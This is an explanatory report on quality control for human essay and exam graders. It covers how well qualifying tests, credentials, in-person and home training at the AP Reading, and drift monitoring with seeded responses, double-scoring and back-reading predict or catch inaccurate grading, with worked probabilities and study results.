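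The disappointing training trials are a poorer guide to essay grading. A clinical examiner has to notice what a candidate does, remember it and score it within minutes, so training might fail because the examiner missed something rather than because the standard was unclear. An essay grader can reread a paragraph with the rubric alongside. The clinical trials also offered little practice. Examiners in the 2026 trial saw two scored examples, whereas each of Raczynski's essay graders studied 18 anchors and ten practice essays. The trials also measured the average effect of training on everyone who took it, including people who were still inaccurate at the end, whom an essay-scoring programme can bar from grading.

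## Setting a qualifying test before live grading

Essay-scoring programmes use a qualifying test to decide which trainees can grade live work. Most of these tests are short, so some weak graders pass by luck and some good ones fail.

### The rules in use

Massachusetts hires a contractor to grade more than six million student responses. According to the state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, trainees first answer the test question themselves. After training, they have two chances to pass a qualifying set. Anyone who fails both can't grade that question, though the rule doesn't stop them from trying to qualify for another. The document doesn't include a pass mark.

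In documentation last updated in 2008, NCES sets NAEP's pass marks at 90% exact agreement on two-point questions, 80% on three-point questions and 70% on questions with four, five or six points. Graders agree more easily on a short scale, so the higher pass marks aren't necessarily harder to reach. If someone fails, the trainer can give them more training, let them grade on probation with extra checks on their work, or ask for their removal from that question or the whole project.

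*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) describes the qualifying rule in an English testing programme that covered 11 US states and territories in 2017. Trainees were given two sets of ten responses and had to match the consensus score on at least seven responses in at least one set. They failed a set if any of their scores was more than a point from the consensus. Baldwin and colleagues give an example of a longer test for a six-point scale, in which trainees must match at least 25 of 50 consensus scores and can be off by more than a point at most twice. Those who fail may retrain and try a different set, but the standard stays the same.

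The mix of scores in a set matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a set of ten essays on a six-point scale contains one 1 and one 6. A grader with serious central tendency, who never gives either score, could still match the other eight and pass with 80%. ETS wants qualifying sets to cover every score, or at least the most common ones. It also accepts tests that use responses to another task if the rubric is general and graders need no special knowledge. Such a test saves work but wouldn't show whether a grader understands the content of a new question.

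### How often the wrong people pass

Suppose a set has ten responses and the pass mark is eight exact matches. If a trainee has the same probability $p$ of matching each consensus score, and errors on different responses are independent, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

A trainee who is right 70% of the time has a 0.38 probability of passing, and one who is right 90% of the time has a 0.93 probability. The table compares this test with others that have the same 80% pass mark. The figures for two attempts assume that the trainee learns nothing between them.

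| True accuracy | 10 responses, one attempt | 10 responses, two attempts | 20 responses, one attempt | 50 responses, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Two attempts at a ten-response test use as many pre-scored responses as one 20-response test, but they let through far more weak graders because one lucky set is enough to pass. A trainee who is right 70% of the time passes 62% of the time with two attempts and 24% of the time with the longer test. The longer test fails more good graders, but only about 4% of those who are right 90% of the time.

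Two programmes with the same pass mark can have very different standards. NCES describes NAEP's criterion as agreement across all the papers in the qualifying sets, which would make it a single test of 20 to 24 papers. On a 20-paper test with a 70% pass mark, a grader who is right 60% of the time has a 25% chance of passing. Under the 2017 rule, which required 70% on either of two sets of ten, the same grader would have a 62% chance, provided no error was larger than one point.

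A programme could stop this by counting both sets together after a retry, but that would be unfair to trainees who learn from their mistakes. Someone who gets five out of ten right, retrains and then gets all ten right has improved, but would still fail because 15 out of 20 is below 80%. A longer second set would be a better compromise, because it would give the trainee a fresh start and make a lucky pass less likely.

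A longer test doesn't help much with graders whose accuracy is close to the pass mark. Even with 50 responses, someone who is right exactly 80% of the time passes only 58% of the time. If a programme considers that level acceptable, it should set the pass mark a little lower. It first has to decide how accurate graders need to be, separately from how many responses they should match on a particular set. *Rater Performance Standards for Classroom Observation Instruments* criticises current practice in rating teachers' lessons for neglecting the question of how accurate raters need to be, and argues that the pass marks of certification tests are an inadequate substitute for an explicit standard.

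The assumption of independent errors is also too simple, because a trainee who has misunderstood one rule will get every response that depends on it wrong and may grade everything else perfectly. A supervisor should look at which responses the trainee missed before deciding between a short explanation and full retraining.

### Adding a rule about large errors

Exact agreement counts a one-point miss and a three-point miss the same, so some programmes also limit large errors. A grader might be right 70% of the time, miss by one point 20% of the time and miss by more 10% of the time. On the ten-response test, banning misses of more than one point lowers this grader's chance of passing from 0.38 to 0.21. The ban doesn't affect a grader who is also right 70% of the time but never misses by more than a point.

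The ban on large errors also fails some good graders. It lowers the chance of passing from 93% to 78% for someone who is right 90% of the time and makes a large error on 2% of responses. Over 50 responses, such a grader has a 64% chance of making at least one large error, so on a longer test Baldwin and colleagues' allowance of two large errors is more reasonable than a complete ban.

Another option is to give partial credit for near misses. Attali (2016) did this in the half-hour training experiment with online workers, reported in *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*. Trainees earned three points for an exact match and one for a one-point miss, and they needed 38 points on 20 essays to pass. Ten exact matches and eight near misses were enough, but so were 12 exact matches, two near misses and six large errors. Limiting large errors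 would require a separate rule.

### Whether passing predicts accurate grading

The best direct test of short qualifying sets used the writing section of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for postgraduate study. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) asked 45 graders to score 75 responses as a qualifying test and then another 100 in place of live grading. All the responses were to one retired question, and experts had already set the correct scores.

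Graders who did better on the test were also more accurate afterwards. Longer tests were more reliable and correlated more strongly with later accuracy, but even ten responses predicted it reasonably well. A ten-response test classified 87% of the 45 graders the same way as all 75 responses did, and misclassified about six.

That figure is hard to judge without the pass rate. If 39 of the 45 passed the long test, a programme could have classified 87% of them correctly by passing everybody. The long test, too, only estimates a grader's accuracy, although it gives a much better estimate.

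Ricker-Pedley also tried a rule against large errors. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but on the shorter tests the rule classified graders much less accurately. A grader who makes one large error in ten responses may have misunderstood the rubric or just had a bad moment, and ten responses are too few to tell which.

Attali's experiment also suggests that test scores predict later grading accuracy. Among the 14 people who passed and finished the later work, test scores had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the next 100 essays. That is a strong correlation, particularly since this group excluded the weakest trainees, but 14 people are too few for a precise estimate.

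The relationship looks much weaker in live grading. Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 graders gave to seeded responses in the 2017 programme, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average error was 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on about one response in seven. Graders who had matched more consensus scores when they qualified did slightly better. An extra ten percentage points on the qualifying sets was associated with an average error no more than about 0.01 points lower, equivalent to one fewer one-point error in 100 responses.

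A large error in qualifying was a more useful warning. Some graders missed by two points on one set, giving a 0 to a response that deserved a 2 or the reverse, and then passed on the other. Their average error in live grading was 0.02 points higher than that of graders with similar exact agreement, or about two extra one-point errors per 100 responses. A supervisor could reasonably check these graders' early work more closely, but the difference is too small to justify dismissing them.

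Palermo's results probably understate how well the test predicts accuracy, because people who failed never graded live work. Suppose trainees' true accuracy ranges from 40% to 95%, and the test removes most of those below 70%. The remaining graders are fairly similar in accuracy, so there are few large differences for the test to predict. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. ETS recommends correcting for it, or running a study in which people who failed the test also grade under live conditions. Ricker-Pedley's study came closer to such a study, since all 45 graders had to do both parts.

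ETS also asks programmes to estimate how consistent a test's decisions are, for instance by checking whether the same graders would pass a second version. Palermo notes that earlier research, including Attali's *Rater Certification Tests* (2019), found that qualifying tests generally have low reliability, largely because they are so short. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* raises a similar concern about people who rate lessons, and uses two datasets to test the common assumption that a few scoring occasions are enough to estimate a grader's error.

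In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied how long the benefit of a qualifying test lasts. They had 46 experienced graders score up to 630 essays each, from one of the GRE's two types of writing task. The influence of a first-day test seemed to last for at least three days of grading. They concluded that testing graders less often than daily was unlikely to make them less accurate, although accuracy might depend on the type of task.

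This is useful evidence against routine daily tests for experienced GRE graders, but new graders may forget the standard sooner. The mix of scores in the study also didn't necessarily match what graders see in live work. Graders with that much experience might have stayed accurate for three days even without a test, so the result is better evidence on how often to repeat a test than on whether to have one.

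### Credentials instead of a test

Checking a degree is easier than preparing and scoring a qualifying set, but Massachusetts does both. In 2023 it required graders of high-school work to have a degree related to the subject, and graders of younger children's work to have at least 48 college credits and two relevant classes. Another version of the state's rules requires every grader to have a four-year degree.

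In Palermo's study, credentials didn't predict accuracy. Graders who had worked on nine or more projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four, and neither a higher degree nor a current teaching job made a difference. However, all the graders had a four-year degree and had passed the qualifying test. The results suggest that a programme gains little by asking such people for further credentials, but not that it could hire people regardless of their qualifications.

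Palermo argues that states should review rules requiring graders to have experience or teaching jobs, which make grading more expensive. Palermo works for a testing company and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the English research reviewed in the same article lends it some support. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2009) and Meadows and Billington (2010) found that people with very different backgrounds graded English examinations with about the same accuracy. Leckie and Baird (2011) found no overall difference in accuracy between novices, experienced graders and team leaders on an English essay. However, Meadows and Billington found that experienced graders were slightly more consistent than people with neither subject knowledge nor teaching experience.

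English essays may be unusually well suited to graders without special credentials, because any educated adult can read them. Suto and colleagues (2011) studied a biology examination and found that the relationship between education and accuracy differed for questions that were more complex to grade. It would be risky to let someone grade olympiad proofs just because they had matched eight of ten consensus scores, since those ten proofs might all use standard methods and the next contestant might use one that the grader can't follow.

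For technical work, credentials give some assurance that a grader can understand a response unlike any in the test, while the test checks whether the grader applies the agreed standard. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* used both. Its graders were board-certified anaesthetists with at least three years of practice after certification. They still completed two days of in-person training and then individual coaching, and took regular tests that compared their scores with a panel's. They had to match the panel exactly on the key elements of a performance and come within one point on the rating scales.

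The panel had scored only 24 videos for both training and testing, so some graders might have remembered the scores if the same videos came up repeatedly. Training people until they pass also gives them more chances to pass by luck, as allowing retries does. This approach makes most sense when experts are scarce and the programme has the resources to coach each one.

### Leaked and easy sets

A leaked set makes the qualifying test much easier to pass. Suppose a trainee who is normally right 60% of the time already knows the scores of four of the ten responses. Their chance of getting at least eight right rises from 17% to 54%. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), secure testing programmes usually publish their specifications and evidence of validity but keep live questions and answer keys secret, because exposure changes what the scores mean. The same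 reasoning applies to tests for graders.

Letting trainees retake the test makes it harder to keep the correct scores secret. A trainee who fails should learn why, but explaining each mistake reveals the correct scores, which the trainee can pass on to others who haven't taken the test. NAEP numbers the papers in its two sets differently, so a list of scores from one set is no use for the other. A programme that qualifies new graders throughout the year needs several equally hard sets and should retire each one after a while. If pass rates rise but accuracy on seeded responses doesn't, the set may have leaked.

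Even a secret set is a poor test if it contains only clear cases. Suppose a grader is right 95% of the time on clear responses and 60% of the time on borderline ones. If live work contains equal numbers of each, the grader's accuracy on it is 77.5%. On a test of ten clear responses with a pass mark of eight, this grader would pass 99% of the time. If five of the ten responses were borderline, the grader would pass 60% of the time.

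In a small physics study, *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people graded ten examination scripts. The intraclass correlation was 0.92 for the seven scripts that were clearly strong or clearly weak, but only 0.28 for the three in the middle. Three scripts are very few, and the statistic exaggerates the contrast because it tends to be low for any group of similar scripts, even if graders make no larger errors on them. Still, in Raczynski's much larger essay experiment, graders were also less accurate on responses that had divided the experts.

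Palermo's data support including harder responses in the test. Differences between responses accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between graders accounted for only 3%. Responses with sophisticated vocabulary or varied sentences were harder to score correctly, as was the work of the youngest children. Palermo suggests including enough such responses in qualifying sets, which might also make the sets better at predicting live accuracy. But a set of only difficult responses would have less certain consensus scores, and a good grader could fail for making a defensible choice.

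### When the trainee is right and the panel is wrong

A qualifying test assumes that the consensus scores are correct. If one is wrong, graders who notice the error lose a mark, while trainees who share the panel's mistake do not. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of matching at least eight of ten correct consensus scores. If one of the ten is wrong and the expert rejects it, they must match at least eight of the other nine, and their chance of passing falls to 77%. If two are wrong and the expert rejects both, it falls to 43%.

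Consensus scores can also become wrong. McClellan gives the example of science questions whose correct answer changes with new discoveries or definitions, such as which diseases are partly hereditary or whether Pluto is a planet. If a qualifying set with the Pluto question had been scored before astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, it would now mark graders' scores wrong when they applied the current definition. ETS advises programmes to re-evaluate their qualifying tests over time.

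The panel should give way to an expert who finds a mistake, but not to one who disagrees with its policy. If a historian thinks a wrong date should lose two points and the rubric deducts one, the historian is disputing a policy decision that every grader has to follow. An expert who can't accept it shouldn't grade that question, because candidates would get different results for the same work. But a mathematician who finds a gap in a proof that the panel gave full marks has found a mistake.

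A programme can separate these cases by letting trainees write a short objection to any consensus score. Someone senior who wasn't on the panel should decide whether the objection is about a fact or the rubric's policy. The programme should also look for responses where the trainees who are most accurate elsewhere disagree with the panel. These trainees may all have misunderstood the same rule, but if several experts independently give the same reason, that is a good reason to review the score. If the panel changes it, supervisors need to recalculate all the results, including those of trainees they have already turned away.

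## Grading in one room or from home

A programme can have its graders train and grade together in one room, or do both online. The Advanced Placement Reading uses both arrangements in the same week, with the same rubrics. In experiments, graders trained either way have been about equally accurate, so the choice depends mostly on other things, such as cost and how graders deal with doubtful cases.

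### A table at the AP Reading

Gómez, in *My Big 3 Takeaways After Being an AP Exam Reader*, describes a first week of grading AP Statistics in Kansas City. Graders spent most of the first day on rubrics, training papers and pre-scored answers. They sat eight to a table with a table leader, who answered their questions and back-read their scores. A question leader settled any doubts the table leader couldn't. The chief reader, who ranks above them, is a university academic who runs the subject's Reading and approves its rubric, according to The Glen Echo.

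Each grader scores only one question, so no single person decides a student's result. Graders get a lot of practice at that question. *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (Barnet, 2025) lists 1,435 graders for 267,690 AP Statistics students in 2025. With six written questions per student, that is about 1,100 answers per grader.

In AP Psychology, graders first have to score 18 sample essays to the official standard. The Glen Echo reports that anyone who can't do so within three attempts has to leave the Reading.

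Gómez found the conversation at the table especially useful for "what if" questions. For example, a student might propose choosing people at random by drawing slips of paper from a hat, but not mention shaking it. The graders learned that this isn't a random selection unless the student reaches in blindly. A rubric can't cover every such case in advance, but at a table all eight graders hear the answer to one person's question.

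Sharing a table also helps newcomers, who numbered more than 5,000 in 2025, according to the College Board. Massey (2026), a first-time grader of AP English Literature in Cincinnati, sat with seven others, nearly all of whom had graded before. Whenever Massey doubted a score, the table leader was there to explain it.

### The same work at home

Testing agencies have moved training online partly because bringing graders together is difficult and expensive, as Knoch, Fairbairn and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the relative effectiveness of online and face-to-face training*. AP graders at home work during the same seven days as those at the sites. ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About Scoring from Home* explains that they choose their own hours but must attend training on the first day, which may take the whole day. Depending on the subject, they train alone or follow a scoring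 leader in a teleconference or online seminar.

Daniel Kelly, a teacher who grades AP U.S. History from home, described the process to a student newspaper, in an article that Best of SNO republished in 2025. He completes modules and quizzes, then scores a pre-graded essay. Table leaders flag anyone whose score is even one point off and give them more training. During the Reading, Kelly grades about 600 essays a week, all answers to the same question. The software keeps every score, and his table leader can look at them at any time without his knowing. If a leader sees a grader awarding one of the rubric's points too readily, they tell the grader to adjust.

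Supervisors' checks took longer on paper. *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face* (Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, 2010) explains that graders wrote their scores by hand and staff then entered them into a database. With online distribution, the software sends the next response to a grader's screen and records the score at once. The College Board's *2024 AP Reading Schedule* has everyone scoring by computer, so graders at AP sites now work this way too. A table leader in Kansas City can therefore combine the scoring records with what the graders say.

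### How AP divides the work

The number of people taking part in the AP Reading more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, from 15,404 to 32,337, according to the College Board's *AP Reading Reader Participation 2016-2025* (2025). In 2025 they worked at home or at one of four sites, in Kansas City, Salt Lake City, Tampa and Cleveland. College Transitions' *When Do AP Scores Come Out in 2026?* (2026) reports five sites for 2026. The College Board's *Become an AP Reader* lists home scoring as an option in every subject.

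Those participation figures are broken down by subject, not by place of work, but one site's plans allow a rough guess at how many graders travelled. Louisville Tourism's *College Board AP Reading Louisville* gives an expected attendance of 2,200 over two sessions. If the other four sites each had as many, about 11,000 people would have travelled, a third of the 2025 total, and most graders would have worked from home. The other sites may be much bigger than Louisville, so this guess could be well off.

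Digital exams have changed what graders read more than where they read it. In 2025 students took about 3.8 million AP exams entirely on computer and another 2 million with the questions on screen but the answers written by hand. Fossil Ridge High School's *2026 AP Exam Schedule* (2025) lists English, history and psychology as fully digital, while calculus, statistics, chemistry and physics still have handwritten answers.

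Home grading didn't depend on this change, because AP was already scanning paper booklets. In English Plus' *Notes on the 2023 AP English Literature Reading* (2023), a grader reported that handwriting was even harder to read in a scan than on paper. Graders heard that year that typed exams had a higher average score than handwritten ones, and this one suspected that legibility was a large part of the reason. Students who typed might also have been stronger or have written more. Now that everyone types the English Literature exam, handwriting no longer affects scores.

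### Three experiments

Wolfe and colleagues, who worked for the testing company Pearson, recruited 120 experienced graders who hadn't used the rubric before and split them into three groups of 40 with similar backgrounds. One group trained online and graded at home, another trained online and graded at a scoring centre, and the third trained in person and graded at the centre. All three groups used the same training examples and scored the same 400 school essays on a four-point scale.

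| | Online training, graded at home | Online training, graded at centre | Training in a room, graded at centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 3.4 | 4.75 | 12 |
| Scoring time (hours) | 15.0 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Exact agreement with consensus score | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Correlation with consensus score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with other graders' average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

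Training in a room took about three times as long, probably because a group moves at the pace of its slowest member and the trainer has to make introductions, hand out papers and answer individual questions. None of the differences in accuracy or agreement was statistically significant. With 40 graders in a group, the margin of error on a difference in exact agreement was about three percentage points either way.

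The groups were matched rather than randomly assigned, and more of the home graders had graduate degrees (45%, against 20% of the others). A more important limitation is that the trainer in the room kept to the written explanations so that all three groups would learn the same content. This made the groups easier to compare but left out much of the open discussion that Gómez valued.

Accuracy was equal across the groups but not high. In every group, 98% of graders matched at least seven of ten consensus scores on one of three qualifying sets, yet on the 400 essays graders matched less than 60% of the consensus scores on average. Luck explains some of the gap, since a grader who is right 57% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of passing at least one of three such sets. The qualifying essays were probably also easier than the rest, a problem that changing where the graders worked would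 not have solved.

In *Online or face-to-face?*, Chamberlain and Taylor (2011) randomly assigned 89 experienced examiners to online or face-to-face training, which makes for a fairer comparison. The examiners marked 30 GCSE history scripts before training and another 30 afterwards. Both groups improved by similar amounts in accuracy and in how consistently they ranked the scripts. There was no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice on the first 30 scripts, but that practice should have helped both groups equally.

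*Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) was the earliest and smallest of the three experiments. It retrained two teams of eight who graded a university's test of academic English, one team online and the other face to face. Both kinds of training brought the graders' severity closer together. The online team may have improved slightly more and become slightly more consistent, while the face-to-face team's scores varied a little more than before. In teams of eight, one or two people could produce these differences.

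Results from live examinations are similar but harder to interpret. The English board AQA moved some of its training online between January 2007 and January 2008. Billington and Davenport (2008), in *Online standardisation trial, Winter 2008*, found no significant change in the size of marking differences for two of the three components that examiners marked on paper. Differences were larger on samples that examiners marked on screen, but Billington and Davenport believed this came from how those samples were chosen and completed.

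These studies mostly tested people who already knew how to grade, so they don't show how much a newcomer like Massey gains from having a person beside them.

### What graders prefer

Wolfe and colleagues also asked graders how satisfied they were, on a scale from 0 to 2. The averages were 1.60 for online training at home, 1.53 for online training at a centre and 1.64 for training in a room. But the average for training in a room covers only 12 of the 40 people trained that way, and the average for training at home includes graders from a separate study of reading tests. Knoch, Read and von Randow found no difference in preference between their two teams.

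In England, many examiners were unhappy with boards' changes to marking and training procedures, including the move online. Chamberlain and Taylor found no sign that online training made examiners less accurate. *Carry on examining*, an AQA survey, found no significant difference in intentions to continue between examiners who had trained online, face to face or both ways. The history examiners in Greatorex and colleagues' report valued their meetings, but the meetings hadn't brought their marks any closer together.

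Graders often like a format for reasons unrelated to scoring. Massey made friends in Cincinnati and came home with new ideas for lessons. Christina Rice, who has young children, graded AP Government from home because a week in Salt Lake City wasn't feasible. She could have been paid for eight hours a day but stopped after three to limit her screen time, according to Best of SNO's *AP readers share process, benefits of grading exams*. A programme that needs 30,000 people has good reason to accommodate both preferences, whatever the effect on accuracy.

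### Shared errors and unspoken doubts

Discussion can correct a mistake or spread it. Suppose two of eight graders would misread a rule if they worked alone, so a quarter of the responses that depend on it would get the wrong score. If the eight discuss the rule, the other six will probably correct the two. But if one of the two is the table leader, all eight may adopt the misreading, and then all of those responses would get the wrong score.

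The shared mistake is also harder to find. If the eight work separately and two of them, picked at random, score the same affected response, they will disagree 43% of the time. If the whole table has adopted the error, they will never disagree. A programme that seats graders together should therefore send second readings to a different table, which is easy when software distributes the work. It also needs to share each ruling with everyone who grades the question, or one table might give credit for the unshaken hat while another refuses it.

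Graders at home are less likely to adopt a neighbour's mistakes, but they may keep their doubts to themselves. According to supervisors' informal notes in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people who had trained in a room seemed to ask for help more often, and more of their questions were about the writing. Home graders asked more about logistics, and those who trained online at the centre asked more about the software.

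Home graders may have had fewer doubts because they could reread the explanations, or they may have had just as many and settled them on their own. Either way, their accuracy didn't suffer on this rubric, which senior graders had already used in a live project. Silence could do more harm with a new rubric, because its writers learn from graders' questions where the wording is unclear. A leader who monitors scores remotely can see that someone gives a point too often, but not that twenty people hesitated before giving it.

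People may not speak up when they train in the same room, either. Knoch and others noted in a 2016 article that large training sessions can be intimidating. A smaller online meeting might work better. In one pilot, AQA invited examiners to a webinar where they could question the principal examiner and hear about trends in that year's answers. In England, Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* says examiners for the main school qualifications must have training before live marking, but boards may provide it in person or remotely.

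### The choice for a small panel

A panel of eight experts is the size of one AP table, with no other tables to check it against. Whether the experts should meet depends largely on how well tested the rubric is. If it is new, they should discuss the first responses together, in person or by video, because their questions will probably lead to changes in the rubric. If it has already worked in a round of grading and comes with well-explained anchors, they can train and grade at home.

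Online training can save time, but it doesn't always. At the rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, eight experts would save about 69 hours between them by training at home, which is a lot if each will grade only 100 responses. However, the researchers adapted materials from an earlier project, and a panel that had to write its own modules might spend more time on them than it saved. AP can spread that work over thousands of graders, but a small panel may do better with a two-hour video call and a shared document.

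Experts who grade unreleased questions or confidential documents may have to travel to a grading site to keep the material secret, even if they would be just as accurate at home. AP graders at a site can't use their own phones or computers in the grading rooms, whereas graders at home need both to do the work.

If the panel does meet, someone should record each ruling. One expert could stay out of the discussions and score a sample using only the rubric and the recorded rulings. If that expert keeps disagreeing with the other seven, the seven may share an error or be applying an unwritten rule.

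## Detecting drift during the grading run

A grader who passed the qualifying test may be applying a different standard a week later. Supervisors detect this drift with seeded responses, double-scoring and back-reading. Large programmes usually combine these checks because each misses problems that another can reveal.

### Seeds, second scores and back-reading

Seeded responses, or seeds, have consensus scores, so a supervisor can tell whether a grader's score was correct, too high or too low. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* analysed a 2017 testing programme in which 5% of the responses graders scored were seeds. ETS describes one programme that made about every 20th response a seed, and another that made every tenth one a seed because it graded only occasionally and wanted to monitor graders more closely. Grading a seed takes as long as grading any other response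 but doesn't produce a score for a student, which limits how many seeds a programme can use.

In double-scoring, a second grader independently scores some of the live responses. NAEP did this for 25% of the responses in its 2000 reading assessment, according to *Reading Interrater Reliability*. In April 2005, NCES's *Summary of the NAEP Item Scoring Process* gave a rate of 25% for trials of new questions and 5% to 25% for the live survey. The 2017 programme double-scored 15%. Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency* gives 10% to 20% as typical of American state tests.

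If one grader gives an essay a 2 and another gives it a 4, at least one of them is wrong, but the scores don't show which. After each grader has been paired with many others over many responses, a supervisor can still see whose scores tend to differ from the rest. NAEP's software could display one grader's scores in the rows of a grid and everyone else's in the columns. Exact agreements fall on the diagonal, so if most of the other entries are on one side of it, that grader is more severe or more lenient than their colleagues.

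Palermo argues that correcting the disagreements found this way, as programmes are often tempted to do, is unfair if only some responses have a second score. In Palermo's example, two students write answers of similar quality. Two graders give the first student's answer a 0 and a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Only one grader scores the second student's answer, giving it a 0, and nobody reviews it.

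In back-reading, a supervisor reads a response that a grader has already scored and considers whether the score is justified. This is the best way to find out why a grader is making mistakes. Seeds might show that a grader scores half a point low, but a supervisor who reads ten essays that grader scored may notice that the low scores all went to essays without a conclusion. In one of ETS's examples, each supervisor monitored 12 experienced graders and back-read at least one or two responses per grader in each session, and more for those who had done badly on the seeds.

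Back-reading is weak because the supervisor usually knows the grader's score. A supervisor who would have given an essay a 3 may see the grader's 4, find reasons for it and let it stand. Examiners tend to agree more closely when the second can see the first one's marks, so back-reading can make grading look better than it is. Supervisors could reduce this bias by writing down their own score before looking at the grader's. Even then, as ETS points out, they are comparing the grader with one senior person's opinion, not a consensus score. Where seeds are impractical, programmes have to rely heavily on that opinion.

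### How many seeds a supervisor needs

Any grader will score a few seeds too low by chance, so a supervisor has to decide how large an average error is worth acting on. If a grader's deviations from the consensus have a standard deviation of $s$, their mean over $n$ seeds has a standard error of

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $s = 0.6$ points and 25 seeds, the standard error is 0.12, so a mean deviation of −0.3 is 2.5 standard errors below zero. A grader with no tendency either way would get a result that far from zero only about once in 80 checks. With nine seeds, the standard error is 0.2, and the same −0.3 is only 1.5 standard errors below zero. Chance alone would produce a deviation at least that large about 13% of the time.

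If one response in 20 is a seed, a grader has to score 500 responses to get through 25 seeds. At 100 responses a day, that takes five days, and by then the drift might have affected hundreds of students. A supervisor needs about 30 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points, and about 125 for the same chance of detecting a shift of 0.15 points.

A double-scored response provides less information about a grader than a seed does, because both scores contain error. If two graders' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.85. Measuring a grader's severity relative to colleagues therefore takes 50 double-scored responses to match the precision that 25 seeds give relative to the consensus. Programmes normally double-score more responses than they seed, which can make up for this.

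Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *The Effect of Sample Size on Increased Precision in Detecting Errant Marking*, made a similar calculation of how many scripts a senior examiner needs to re-mark. They used the marks out of 30 that a graduate, a teacher and an experienced marker had each given to 98 English scripts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-mark difference, the senior examiner would need to re-mark 21 of the graduate's scripts, 15 of the teacher's or 13 of the experienced marker's. For a three-mark difference, 11, eight or seven would be enough. The study had only one marker of each type, so it isn't good evidence that experience reduces the number of scripts needed.

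These samples are also too small for detecting severity, because Al-Bayatti and Jones ignored whether each mark was too high or too low. The experienced marker's marks differed from the senior examiner's by an average of 3.3 in either direction. If the high and low marks balanced out, the signed differences would have a standard deviation of about 4.2, rather than the 2.7 the researchers used. The senior examiner would then need about 30 scripts to detect a tendency to be two marks too harsh or too generous. At the time, AQA's senior examiners re-marked ten scripts at the start of marking and 15 about halfway through, with more if they found a problem.

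### A running chart for one grader

Drift is a change over time, so a supervisor needs to see a grader's results in chronological order. The hypothetical grader below scores 500 short answers a day, including 25 seeds, and has a standard deviation of 0.6. The normal range is within two standard errors of zero.

| Day | Mean deviation that day (25 seeds) | Mean over the last three days (75 seeds) | Mean since day 1 |
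|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | | +0.04 |
| 2 | −0.04 | | 0.00 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| 7 | −0.28 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| 8 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| *Normal range* | *±0.24* | *±0.14* | |

The grader becomes more severe from about day 4. The daily figure leaves its normal range only on day 7 and is back inside by day 8. The three-day average leaves its range on day 6 and stays outside. The average since day 1 is the least useful because the accurate early days dilute the later ones. On day 8 it shows a severity of about a tenth of a point, less than half the recent figure. NAEP's agreement reports were also cumulative, so staff printed them from time to time and compared them with earlier copies.

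The chart would miss central tendency, because scores that are too high on weak seeds and too low on strong ones cancel out. Separate charts for weak and strong seeds would show the problem within a few days.

Poor results on the chart may also come from the seeds. If most graders score the same seed too low, it may be unusually hard or have the wrong consensus score. In one of ETS's examples, staff reviewed each seed's results every quarter and flagged any seed that graders scored correctly less than 60% of the time. They didn't remove a seed for poor results alone, and an expert reread it first. If the consensus score was wrong, staff replaced the seed, and if the response was too close to a boundary, they might use it for training instead.

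### False alarms among many graders

The chart's normal range contains a steady grader's daily result about 95% of the time, so over ten days a steady grader has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose a programme has 100 graders, and five of them have drifted by 0.3 points. With 25 seeds each, a limit of two standard errors will flag three or four of the five on an average day, along with about four graders who haven't drifted. More than half of the alarms are therefore false. A limit of three standard errors reduces false alarms to about one every four days, but on any given day it catches only one or two of the five.

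A better rule is for the supervisor to respond to the first alarm by back-reading some of the grader's recent work and waiting for the next day's seeds before deciding whether to retrain the grader. A steady grader has about a one in 1,000 chance of triggering alarms in the same direction on two consecutive days, whereas a grader who has drifted by 0.3 points has a nearly even chance. Supervisors in the 2017 programme did roughly this, using results from seeds and double-scoring to decide whose work to back-read.

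### When the whole panel drifts

Sometimes all the graders drift together, for example because a supervisor has told everyone to be more generous about weak conclusions. If 60 graders all become 0.3 points more lenient, the differences between them stay the same, so double-scoring doesn't detect the change. Agreement may even improve if they all begin to avoid the highest and lowest scores. Supervisors who have adopted the new standard won't notice the drift in back-reading either.

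Seeds can reveal this kind of drift because the senior graders fixed the consensus scores before the drift began. The panel's average is also far more precise than any individual's. Sixty graders with 25 seeds each produce 1,500 scores, which would give a standard error of about 0.015 if the errors were independent. The actual error is larger because graders tend to make the same mistakes on the same response. Sixty graders who score a few hundred different seeds between them therefore give a better estimate of the drift than 60 who all score the same 25.

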